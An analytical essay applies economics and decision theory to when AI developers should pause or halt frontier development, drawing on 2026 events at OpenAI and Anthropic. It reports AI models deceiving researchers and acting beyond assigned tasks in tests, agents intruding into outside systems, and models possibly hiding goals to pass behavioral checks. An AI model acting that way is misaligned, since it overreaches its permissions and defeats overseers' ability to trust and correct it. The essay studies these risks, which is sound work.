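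Companies sometimes stop work after bad news. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra models might have critical capability in cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that such a model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI was already dealing with an intrusion by its agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

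OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Other work had to wait until it met stricter security rules, and the company said that raising its standards had come at great cost and delayed research. Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

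These costs make the slowdown better evidence than a promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the slowdown came only days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, so OpenAI didn't wait for its main rival. But the slowdown was well short of a halt. Some Astra training continued under the new controls, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, with its strongest cybersecurity abilities limited to trusted testers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had described its original framework as out of date for systems that can hack on their own.

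At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) summarizes the report. The model was a major advance at working without human help. But in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI publicly confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

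Here a test result clearly changed a decision, and OpenAI gave up a flagship product. But the decision affected only one release, and the program continued. OpenAI had launched three other models that month, so it still had something new to sell, and in November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A company willing to give up one model for two months might still refuse to stop developing stronger ones, which would be a much larger sacrifice.

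Testing a new version after a failure raises another difficulty. In the worked example, suppose a developer who fails the test may try once more, and continues if either attempt passes. If nothing has really changed and the two results err independently, 96 percent of tractable cases will pass at least once, but so will 19 percent of intractable ones, and the test then adds nothing. After a failure and then a pass, the chance that alignment is tractable is only 16 percent, well below the 41 percent needed to justify continuing.

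Bostrom's policy avoids this mistake because it takes every earlier failure into account. A later pass should count for much more if researchers found and fixed the cause of the failure than if they trained the model until the test stopped detecting the problem. Outsiders would need to know which happened before treating GPT-6.2 Astra as evidence that OpenAI had solved the problem in GPT-6.1.

OpenAI has also proposed making such decisions earlier. On the day news of the cancellation broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A decision at that point could prevent dangers that arise inside a company before any release. A full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, is still an aspiration.

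### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists have studied why people persist with projects that are going badly, a pattern they call *escalation of commitment*. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as a company's financial vice president. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development. The rest learned that another executive had already chosen. Each student then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

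Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Bad results made much less difference to students who had inherited the decision, so the first group seems to have given more because it wanted to justify its own choice.

Money already spent has a similar effect. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), asked people to imagine that they ran a company developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. With the project 90 percent complete, a competitor began selling a better plane. 85 percent said they would spend the remaining money to finish theirs. Only 17 percent of another group agreed to spend a similar sum when there was no earlier investment.

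Some evidence also comes from real decisions. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. New managers may have found it easier to admit that the loans had failed, though a bank in trouble might also be more likely to replace its managers.

Scott Armstrong and colleagues (1993) found little sign of the effect in decisions about advertising and product design. Students dividing imaginary money also differ from executives who have a board, investors and competitors. Persisting after a failure can be reasonable, too. In the worked example, someone who began 80 percent sure that alignment was tractable should continue after a failed test. An observer who sees a company continue after a failure can't easily tell whether its leaders are escalating or were confident to begin with.

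It would be easier to tell if the leaders had said in advance what result would make them stop. Itamar Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people were less likely to increase their commitment to a losing course of action when they had set minimum targets beforehand, and when they expected others to judge them on how they made the decision rather than its outcome. AI companies could apply both findings, for example by publishing the test scores at which they would cancel a training run.

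None of these experiments measured how often an AI company would ignore a warning, but the tolerance in the worked example is so small that even a weak tendency to escalate would matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. That record would be respectable for most businesses, but it is far short of 97 percent reliability.

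### What outside assessors could change

Outside assessors didn't choose the program, so they have less reason to defend it. They could set the standard for a pass before anyone sees the results and keep a record of failed attempts. Their effect depends on whether they can act on what they find.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. An outside review is required only if the company's report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, although the trust can request one at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They cannot block a model, and the company asks them to publish their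 comments within 30 days of receiving the report, which could be after the company has acted.

Amodei wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could notice when a company retrains a model to get past a test, which a reviewer reading a finished report would probably miss. OpenAI has added an internal alignment evaluation that can block a model before OpenAI's staff use it. An internal check may work well, but the company that runs it can also waive it.

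If a company would press on after 10 percent of failed tests, continuing the program for the sake of the test is worth about 1.9 less than halting at once in the worked example. If assessors had the legal power to stop the company and used it in three quarters of the cases where it would otherwise press on, the chance of pressing on after a failed test would fall to 2.5 percent. Continuing for the test would then be worth about 0.2 more than halting. If the assessors could only publish their objections, the improvement would depend on how much the company feared embarrassment, lawsuits or the loss of staff.

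Governments could provide that power. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, and OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Public assessors would still need skilled staff and full access to the models. If a lack of either raised the share of intractable cases that passed from 10 to 13 percent, the test in the example would be worthless even if the company obeyed every result.

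## Staged commitment and irreversible steps

A developer rarely has to commit to an entire program at once. It can train one model, study it, and then decide whether to train the next. Economists call this freedom a *real option*, the right but not the duty to invest, wait or abandon. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that such options matter because a firm usually can't recover the money it has sunk into an investment, but can often delay investing until it knows more.

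A developer has a reason to wait if it can take an irreversible step later, but it also has a reason to start if it can abandon the program partway through. Which reason is stronger for AI depends largely on how people find out whether the program is safe.

### Why irreversibility favors holding back

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied choices such as whether to preserve land or develop it. People can develop a wilderness later, but they can't restore it afterward. If they will learn more about its value, this asymmetry favors leaving it alone for now. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

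*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) gives a simple two-period version, which also works on the common scale. Suppose a program is equally likely to succeed or to end in disaster, and researchers will know which by the end of the first period. Going ahead now is worth 50. A planner who forgets that the information is coming compares this with the 40 from not going ahead, and so goes ahead. Waiting, and then going ahead only after good news, is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. The difference of 20 is the *quasi-option value* of holding back. Going ahead immediately makes sense only if the first-period benefits are worth more than 20.

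Fisher points out that this is a value of information that depends on not yet having launched the system, since the same news is worth nothing to someone who already has. He also shows that it is equivalent to the value of a firm's option to postpone building a factory.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The step is hard to undo, and its consequences are uncertain.
- Useful information will arrive before the next decision.
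- The information will arrive even if nobody takes the step.
- Holding back leaves the step available later.

Meeting all of these conditions doesn't rule out an irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that the effect only adds a cost, which a large enough immediate benefit can outweigh. They also accept the economist Myrick Freeman's objection that if people can learn about a development only by carrying out some of it, the case for doing some of it becomes stronger. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without clearing the land, and Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions are more like this.

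The original result covers all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. Economists have since argued about other choices of degree. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, contend that the effect holds for most of these too, and that earlier critics mistook sufficient conditions for necessary ones. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies an exception when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The original result fits the launch of superintelligence fairly well, because that is close to an all-or-nothing choice, but it is less secure for decisions about how quickly to raise capability, which are a matter of degree.

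### Research in stages

The freedom to stop can justify starting a project that looks like a waste of money. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) studies projects that produce a benefit only when completed. The funder pays for one stage at a time, learns more about the final benefit from each stage, and can quit at any point.

Let *C* be the expected cost of finishing, *μ* the expected benefit, and *σ* the standard deviation of that benefit. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the benefit follows a normal curve and that the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The funder should then continue as long as

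*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *μ*],

where *Y* is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. If finishing will cost 10 and *σ* is also 10, the funder should continue as long as the expected benefit is above about 3. Someone who had to commit to the whole project would need an expected benefit of 10. If *σ* is 20, the funder should continue even with an expected benefit as low as −10. Nobody would ever collect that negative benefit, because the funder would quit first, and the wide uncertainty leaves a good chance that the next few stages will reveal something valuable.

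A two-stage project shows where the extra value comes from. Stage one costs 2 and has a 10 percent chance of finding a lead, meaning an approach that might work. Stage two costs 20 and has a 50 percent chance of producing a benefit of 100 if stage one found a lead, and no chance otherwise.

Someone who commits to both stages pays 22 for a 5 percent chance of 100, and loses 17 on average. Someone who can stop after stage one pays 20 only after finding a lead, when stage two is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30. Stage one costs 2 and has a 10 percent chance of finding a lead, so the project is worth 0.1 × 30 − 2 = 1 and is worth starting even though it will probably fail. If the developer continued in just 6 percent of the cases where stage one found no lead, the average loss from doing so would be more than 1, and the project would no longer be worth starting.

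### How much danger the first stage can carry

In this example, as in Roberts and Weitzman's model, a failed stage costs only money. Research on dangerous systems can also put at risk what people already have. Suppose the status quo is worth 40 and the benefit of 100 would come on top of it. Suppose also that stage one has a probability *x* of causing a disaster that destroys both the status quo and any chance of the benefit. Starting is worthwhile only if

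(1 − *x*)(40 + 3) − 2 > 40,

which requires *x* to be below 1/43, or about 2.3 percent. A danger that small cancels the whole gain, because the project risks 40 to gain 1. Better odds of a lead raise the limit:

| Chance that stage one finds a lead | Gain from starting if stage one is safe | Largest acceptable chance of disaster in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 4 | 8.7% |
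| 30% | 7 | 14.3% |

The limit on acceptable danger depends on whose losses count. A developer who pays for the research and expects to collect the benefit, but ignores everyone else's stake in the status quo, would start stage one if the danger were below 33 percent. That is about fourteen times the limit from the full calculation when the chance of a lead is 10 percent.

Danger in stage two matters less at the outset, because stage two will probably never happen. If stage one is safe, the project is worth starting as long as the chance of disaster in stage two is below 11 percent. Once the developer has found a lead, stage two is worth carrying out if that chance is below 33 percent, because the money for stage one is already spent. A regulator who reviews each stage only when it arrives may therefore reasonably approve a risk that would have made the project not worth starting.

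The speed of the research also matters. In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause at the beginning adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, so a first stage lasting that year would narrowly stay within the 2.3 percent limit. By month 12, the model in use adds that much in a single month, and the same research would have to finish in about 40 days to stay within the limit. Stage one can therefore be worth doing with today's models but not with next year's, even if its cost and its odds of finding a lead stay the same.

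### Learning by building and learning by waiting

Uncertainty can favor starting or waiting, depending on what resolves it. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in projects that take a long time to build. *Technical uncertainty* is about how difficult the project is, which can be learned only by working on it. *Input cost uncertainty* is about prices and regulations, which change whether or not anyone is building.

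Two of his examples show how they differ. In one, a project worth $2.80 when completed has a first phase that costs $1 and an even chance of needing a second phase that costs $4. The expected cost is $3, so a firm that commits to finishing would lose 20 cents on average. But a firm that abandons the project if it needs the second phase makes −$1 + 0.5 × $2.80 = $0.40 on average, so it should start.

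In the other example, a project costs $3 now and is worth $3.20. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now makes 20 cents. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, makes 0.5 × $1.20 = 60 cents on average. The firm should wait, even though the project is already profitable.

Pindyck then calculates the highest expected cost at which a firm should invest in a project worth 10 on completion. With no uncertainty, the limit is 8.9, because the firm must wait years for the payoff. With technical uncertainty so large that the standard deviation of the total cost equals its expected value, the limit rises to 13.8. If instead the cost drifts with prices and regulations by about 20 percent a year, the limit falls to 4.9. He thinks technical uncertainty matters more than uncertainty about prices and regulations only in cases like research and development.

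He applies the model to American nuclear plants at the end of 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island. A kilowatt of completed capacity was worth about $2,000 and had an expected cost of $1,435. If the only uncertainty was technical, building was worthwhile up to an expected cost of between $1,609 and $1,881, so the average plant was a good investment. But regulations were also changing unpredictably, and a high estimate of that uncertainty lowered the limit to about $870. In that case, utilities would have done better to stop work even on plants that were 40 percent complete.

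### Which kind of uncertainty alignment involves

The difficulty of alignment at first seems to be a technical uncertainty, which would favor continuing. Nobody can be sure that a technique will work on a much more capable model until such a model exists. If building it is the only way to find out, developers learn nothing just by waiting.

But Pindyck mentions in a footnote that a firm may have a third choice: commissioning an engineering study before it builds. Much alignment research is like that study. Researchers can examine how existing models represent goals, why they deceive, and whether a method for training one model also works on the next, all without a more capable model. The argument for holding back therefore applies to the decision about whether to build one, just as it applies to clearing land when the wild plants there can be studied without clearing it.

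Some of the uncertainty also resolves with time. Governments may agree on rules, or rivals may fall behind. A pause without research would resolve only this kind of uncertainty.

A study can be the best first step even when it is much less informative than building. In an earlier example, alignment had a 10 percent chance of being tractable, and learning the answer for certain raised the value of the developer's choice from 40 to 45. Suppose that building the next model would give the answer but has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster first. Studying existing models is safe but has only a 50 percent chance of giving the answer.

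| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Halt without learning more | 40 |
| Study existing models, and halt if that gives no answer | 42.5 |
| Build the next model to get the answer | 42.75 |
| Study existing models first, and build only if that gives no answer | 43.9 |

Building right away is better than relying on the study alone, but studying first and then deciding whether to build is better than either. In half of the cases this avoids the danger of building, and in the rest it only loses time. It remains the best plan as long as the loss from delay is less than about 1.1 points.

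The size of that advantage depends on how much developers can learn from existing models. If Bostrom is right that progress will be fastest once researchers can examine the finished system, developers will have to build fairly capable systems before they can learn much, and what matters is how safely they can build them. If Amodei is right that work on current models has become much more productive, developers have less reason to build the next system before studying the ones they have. Either way, they lose little by studying existing models first, unless time is very valuable or those models are themselves dangerous to run.

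### Three models of learning about a dangerous technology

Economists who study AI regulation have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) favor slow adoption. In their model, a new technology speeds up economic growth but may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't stop using it. People learn about the risk only from the passage of time. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least harm.

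In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability that the technology is disastrous is 20 percent, and if it is, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent. Half of the industries using the technology when disaster struck would be unable to switch back. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

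In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that time alone is enough to reveal a technology's harms. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use the technology. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

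Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that harmful AI also does damage of 4, and that the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. Gans's assumptions about learning by doing then imply these levels of adoption in the first period:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | People learn and can reverse adoption | People learn but can't reverse adoption |
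|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | full | full | 69% |
| 26% | none | full | 47% |
| 30% | none | full | none |
| 45% | none | none | none |

If the chance of harm is 30 percent, full use has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. The experiment is still worthwhile if people can reverse adoption, because they have a 70 percent chance of finding AI safe and keeping its benefits in the second period, which is worth 0.63 today. If they can't reverse it, they should not start, because they would be stuck with any harm they discovered. Irreversibility makes an optimist more cautious when the chance of harm is 20 percent, but at 26 percent, someone who would otherwise reject AI should still try it on a limited scale.

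Gans focuses mainly on harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a government can often respond to after they appear. His case for speed doesn't extend to an irreversible loss of control, because people would have no second period in which to use what they had learned.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator and is more willing to gamble, perhaps because it would keep much of the gain while other people bore much of the harm. They find that the regulator should set an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the firm can scale up in each period, and revise it as evidence comes in.

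The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax. If a firm with a taste for risk slows down, it has probably learned something that would worry the regulator too, so its private knowledge helps everyone. If the firm wants to go faster, it cannot exceed the cap, whatever it says it knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the degrees of risk-taking they consider. Under somewhat narrower conditions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon. The same policy works if safety research makes the technology less dangerous over time, even if reducing the danger becomes harder at higher levels.

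The three models differ mainly in the source of information. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn just as quickly without using the technology, so early adoption adds danger but no knowledge. Gans, in his case for speed, assumes that people learn only by using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo let the regulator weigh both sources. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge in their conclusion that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the danger, so the disagreement is largely about facts rather than principles.

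### When the bad news is the disaster

Learning by doing works well if small failures come before large ones, but not if a technology seems safe until it causes a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a line of development is dangerous and, if it is, that each new model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. After ten models without one, a reasonable observer would put the chance that the line is dangerous at 8 percent. But someone who decided at the outset to build all ten would have accepted a 13 percent chance of disaster.

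An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), calls the resulting state of mind "weak optimism". Each success makes a firm a little more confident, just enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would want to stop. The paper shows that this is the worst way for a firm to learn, for society, and that it can be worse than learning nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo think it arises naturally when harms are rare and extreme, as with engineered pandemics or misaligned AI. A hard limit protects against weak optimism because it applies even when the firm feels confident.

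In June 2026 they judged with hindsight that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments had been premature, because people had learned a great deal from stronger models without the models doing significant harm. That summer, OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. The incident supports learning by doing, because it showed that developers can get a serious warning without a catastrophe. It also showed that AI systems can now do damage while people are learning.

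### Can people undo a halt?

The argument for holding back depends on the halt being reversible, and a halt that can never be lifted is not. On the common scale, a permanent halt loses 60 if the program would have succeeded, while continuing loses 40 if the program would have failed. If neither choice can be undone, irreversibility is no reason to prefer either, and the break-even probability of success remains 40 percent.

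Suppose instead that researchers will learn during the halt whether the program would succeed, and let *ρ* be the chance that people can restart it after good news. If *p* is the probability of success, halting is worth 40 + 60*pρ* and continuing is worth 100*p*. Continuing is better only if

*p* > 40/(100 − 60*ρ*).

| Chance of being able to restart | Break-even probability of success |
|---|---|
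| 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 100% | 100% |

A program with a 60 percent chance of success should therefore continue if people would have a 50 percent chance of restarting it, and halt if that chance is 90 percent. The table leaves out the benefits people lose and the other dangers they face during a halt, both of which limit how long the halt should last. Its results also depend on the research settling the question, because restarting later is no better than continuing now if researchers learn nothing.

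Pindyck's advice to stop work on nuclear plants depended on a similar assumption, that stopping cost nothing and construction could resume later. Some utilities went further and cancelled their plants, including one that was more than 90 percent complete. A firm that cancels a plant, lets the workforce go and sells the equipment gives up much of the option to finish it later, which is what made waiting attractive.

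AI developers could lose expertise in the same way. Papers, code and stored models would survive a long halt, but much of the skill of training large models belongs to teams whose members would find other work, and fewer students would enter the field. A pause with research would keep many of these people working on related problems, which would preserve the ability to restart and produce knowledge that might justify doing so.

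Whatever helps a legitimate program restart quickly also helps someone who wants to break the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban research into better algorithms, which would make a secret program harder to run and an authorized one slower to resume. Storing models and chips under international control might preserve the option to restart more safely than leaving them with the companies, but restarting would then depend on whether the governments in charge could agree.

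Political lock-in could matter more than lost skill. Besides the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could become permanent, companies that profited from the pause and officials who enforced it might resist ending it. Political pressure could also end a pause before the research was finished.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends partly on whether an action's effects fade by themselves and partly on whether people could undo them if they tried. A halt with an expiry date ends unless governments renew it, while an open-ended one lasts until they agree to lift it. The expiry date makes a permanent mistake less likely but also makes development more likely to resume without good evidence. To limit both dangers, governments could set a review date and say in advance which findings would justify restarting.

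Some steps in continuing a program are harder to undo than others. A company can withdraw a product from sale or delete a model it has kept to itself, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or make rivals forget a published method. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Deaths from disease during a halt are irreversible too. Developers can still rank steps by how hard they are to undo and require stronger evidence for the hardest ones. A developer might, for example, train and study a model under tight security on modest evidence, but require much more before giving the model control over its own successors.

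## Spreading research over several long shots

A funder can back many alignment projects at once, even if each will probably fail. If one working solution is enough and the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

where *n* is the number of projects and *p* is each one's chance of success. Twenty projects with a 2 percent chance each therefore have a 33 percent chance of producing a solution.

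Now suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the problem is too hard for any of the 20 projects. If each project still has a 2 percent chance overall, its chance when the problem is solvable is 0.02/0.30, or about 6.7 percent. The chance that at least one project works is 0.30 × (1 − 0.933^20), or about 22 percent.

| Number of projects | Independent | All fail together in 70% of cases | All fail together in 90% of cases |
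|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 20 | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 29% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 30% | 10% |

Correlation between the projects' outcomes hardly matters when there are five projects, but it is the most important factor when there are a hundred. Suppose the program succeeds only if at least one project works, and halting is worth 40. Ignoring costs, 26 independent projects would be enough to make continuing better than halting. But if there is a 70 percent chance that all the projects fail together, no number of them would be enough.

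The projects are worth more if the developer can wait for the results. If researchers run all twenty safely during a halt and the program resumes only after a success, the plan is worth, before costs, 60 with independent projects and 53 with correlated ones, both well above 40.

Failures are also more informative when projects are correlated. If the projects are independent, the next one still has a 2 percent chance of success after twenty failures. If there is initially a 70 percent chance that the problem is too hard, twenty failures raise that chance to 90 percent and lower the next project's chance of success to about 0.65 percent.

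### What could make alignment approaches fail together

It may be impossible to control systems much more capable than people. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) treats this as the pessimistic one of three broad scenarios, in which the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as training on human feedback are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it.

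Approaches can also fail together even when the problem is solvable. Many of them judge a model by its behavior, so a model that hid its goals during training and testing could fool all of those. Methods developed on today's models might all stop working on stronger ones. A short deadline would rule out every approach that needed more time.

Anthropic wrote that if its training methods went well, its models would appear aligned even in very hard tests. That could mean alignment was easy, or that the models were deceiving everyone. The company made what it called a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model, because it thought other methods had almost no chance of telling these cases apart.

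An approach that doesn't share the others' weakness is worth extra money. If twenty projects each have a 2 percent chance of success, but there is a 70 percent chance that a shared weakness makes them all fail, a twenty-first project with that weakness adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a solution. A project with the same 2 percent chance but without the weakness adds 1.6 points.

### A portfolio that includes evidence for halting

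In 2023 Anthropic described its research as a portfolio covering three scenarios. In the optimistic one, its work would mainly speed up the benefits of AI. In the intermediate one, its techniques might prevent a catastrophe. In the pessimistic one, it would gather evidence that safety techniques can't work and try to persuade the world's institutions to stop the development of dangerous AI. The company also described a slightly less pessimistic case, in which AI progress might halt while safety research continued.

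The plan treats failed techniques as a key sign that the problem is insoluble and relies on research on detecting misalignment to convince others. This is a sensible use of correlated failure, but the company recognized that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so the failures might come too late to serve as a warning. It therefore said it should act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

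Anthropic's public position is now more confident. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". His promise to stop is less specific than the 2023 document about what might show that safe AI is impossible.

The same month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause applied only to releases. An outside group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) said the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Gan cites Anthropic's own rough estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. These facts fit a company that expects the intermediate scenario and has mostly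 promised, rather than carried out, its plan for the pessimistic one.

### Which project to try first

A funder who can't run every project at once has to choose an order. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved this problem for a searcher who tries projects one at a time and uses only the best result.

Suppose a project costs *c* and has a probability *p* of yielding a prize *R*, and the searcher already has a result worth *z*. Trying the project improves on that result by *R* − *z* with probability *p*, so it is worthwhile if *p*(*R* − *z*) is greater than *c*. The two are equal when

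*z* = *R* − *c*/*p*.

Weitzman calls this value the project's *reservation price*. The searcher should try the project with the highest reservation price first, and stop once the best result so far is worth more than the reservation price of every untried project.

A project that costs 0.5 and has a 2 percent chance of returning 100 scores 100 − 0.5/0.02 = 75. One that costs 1 and has a 50 percent chance of returning 60 scores 60 − 1/0.5 = 58. The long shot therefore ranks first, although its expected profit is only 1.5, compared with 29 for the other project.

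The reason is that winning 60 wouldn't end the search. A 2 percent chance of improving 60 to 100 is worth 0.8, more than the long shot's cost of 0.5, so the searcher would still try the long shot. Winning 100 would end the search and save the cost of the even bet, but this happens only 2 percent of the time, so trying the long shot first gains just 0.02 on average. Trying the even bet at some point matters much more than the order.

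Weitzman gives a similar example with two ways to cut a factory's costs. One takes a year and 15 units of money to develop, and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The other takes two years and 20 units, and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. At 10 percent annual interest, the safer process is worth 55.5 on its own and the long shot 19.7. Yet a plan that starts with the long shot is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for one that starts with the safer process.

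This preference for long shots depends on their having larger prizes. If every project offers the same prize, the rule favors the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Alignment projects may be close to this case, since any method that made superintelligence safe would deliver most of the benefit. A long shot would then deserve priority only if its cost were low enough to make up for its lower chance of success.

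### When trying a project can do harm

The reservation price assumes that a searcher who fails keeps whatever they already had, which isn't true of research that could cause a disaster. In a footnote, Weitzman allows for a catastrophic accident that ends the search and destroys all rewards. If its probability is *q*, the formula becomes

*z* = ((1 − *q*)*pR* − *c*) / ((1 − *q*)*p* + *q*).

A 1 percent chance of such an accident in each project lowers the long shot's score from 75 to about 50 and the even bet's only from 58 to 57, so the even bet now ranks first. The long shot's score falls more because its chance of an accident is half its chance of success. If the searcher can also halt and keep 40, the long shot isn't worth trying at all once the chance of an accident exceeds 1.7 percent.

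The rule also assumes that the searcher can recognize success. On that assumption, the plan of running twenty correlated projects during a halt was worth 53. But if each failed project has a 2 percent chance of looking like a success, an apparent solution will turn up 48 percent of the time. If the developer then resumes the program with an apparent solution chosen at random, it will be real in only about 40 percent of those cases. Resuming is then hardly better than halting, and almost all of the 13-point gain from the research disappears. A large portfolio needs a stricter test of success than a single project because it gives false solutions more chances to appear.

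A developer can also launch a system without first testing its alignment method. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies searchers who may take an option without inspecting it. They save the cost of inspection but may get something worse than they expected. Allowing this can change both the best order in which to inspect options and the best time to stop searching.

### Correlated projects and deadlines

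Weitzman's rule assumes that projects are independent. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should start with a project whose result is informative about the others, but he saw no simple general rule for this. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices still give the best search order in a large class of cases where the searcher learns about the alternatives along the way.

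A deadline makes long shots less attractive in a search that tries one project at a time. If the factory had time to develop only one process, it should choose the safer one, which is worth almost three times as much on its own. Weitzman's rule also doesn't account for abandoning a project midway or running several at the same time.

Running long shots at the same time wastes little money. Suppose each of twenty independent projects takes a year, costs 0.5 and has a 2 percent chance of success. Trying them in turn and stopping at the first success takes about 17 years and costs 8.3 on average. Running them all together takes one year and costs 10. The extra cost is small because long shots rarely succeed early enough to make the later projects unnecessary.

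### Problems of unknown difficulty

These examples give each project a known chance of success, but researchers often don't know even roughly how much work a problem needs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests a simple model for such problems. A problem is solved once people have spent a certain amount of resources on it, and not before. If that amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between *x* and *y* on a logarithmic scale, the chance of success after spending *z* is

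ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Every doubling of resources then adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success. For example, if a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, each doubling adds 7.5 points. A 40 percent chance of success takes about 25 times as many researcher-years as a 5 percent chance.

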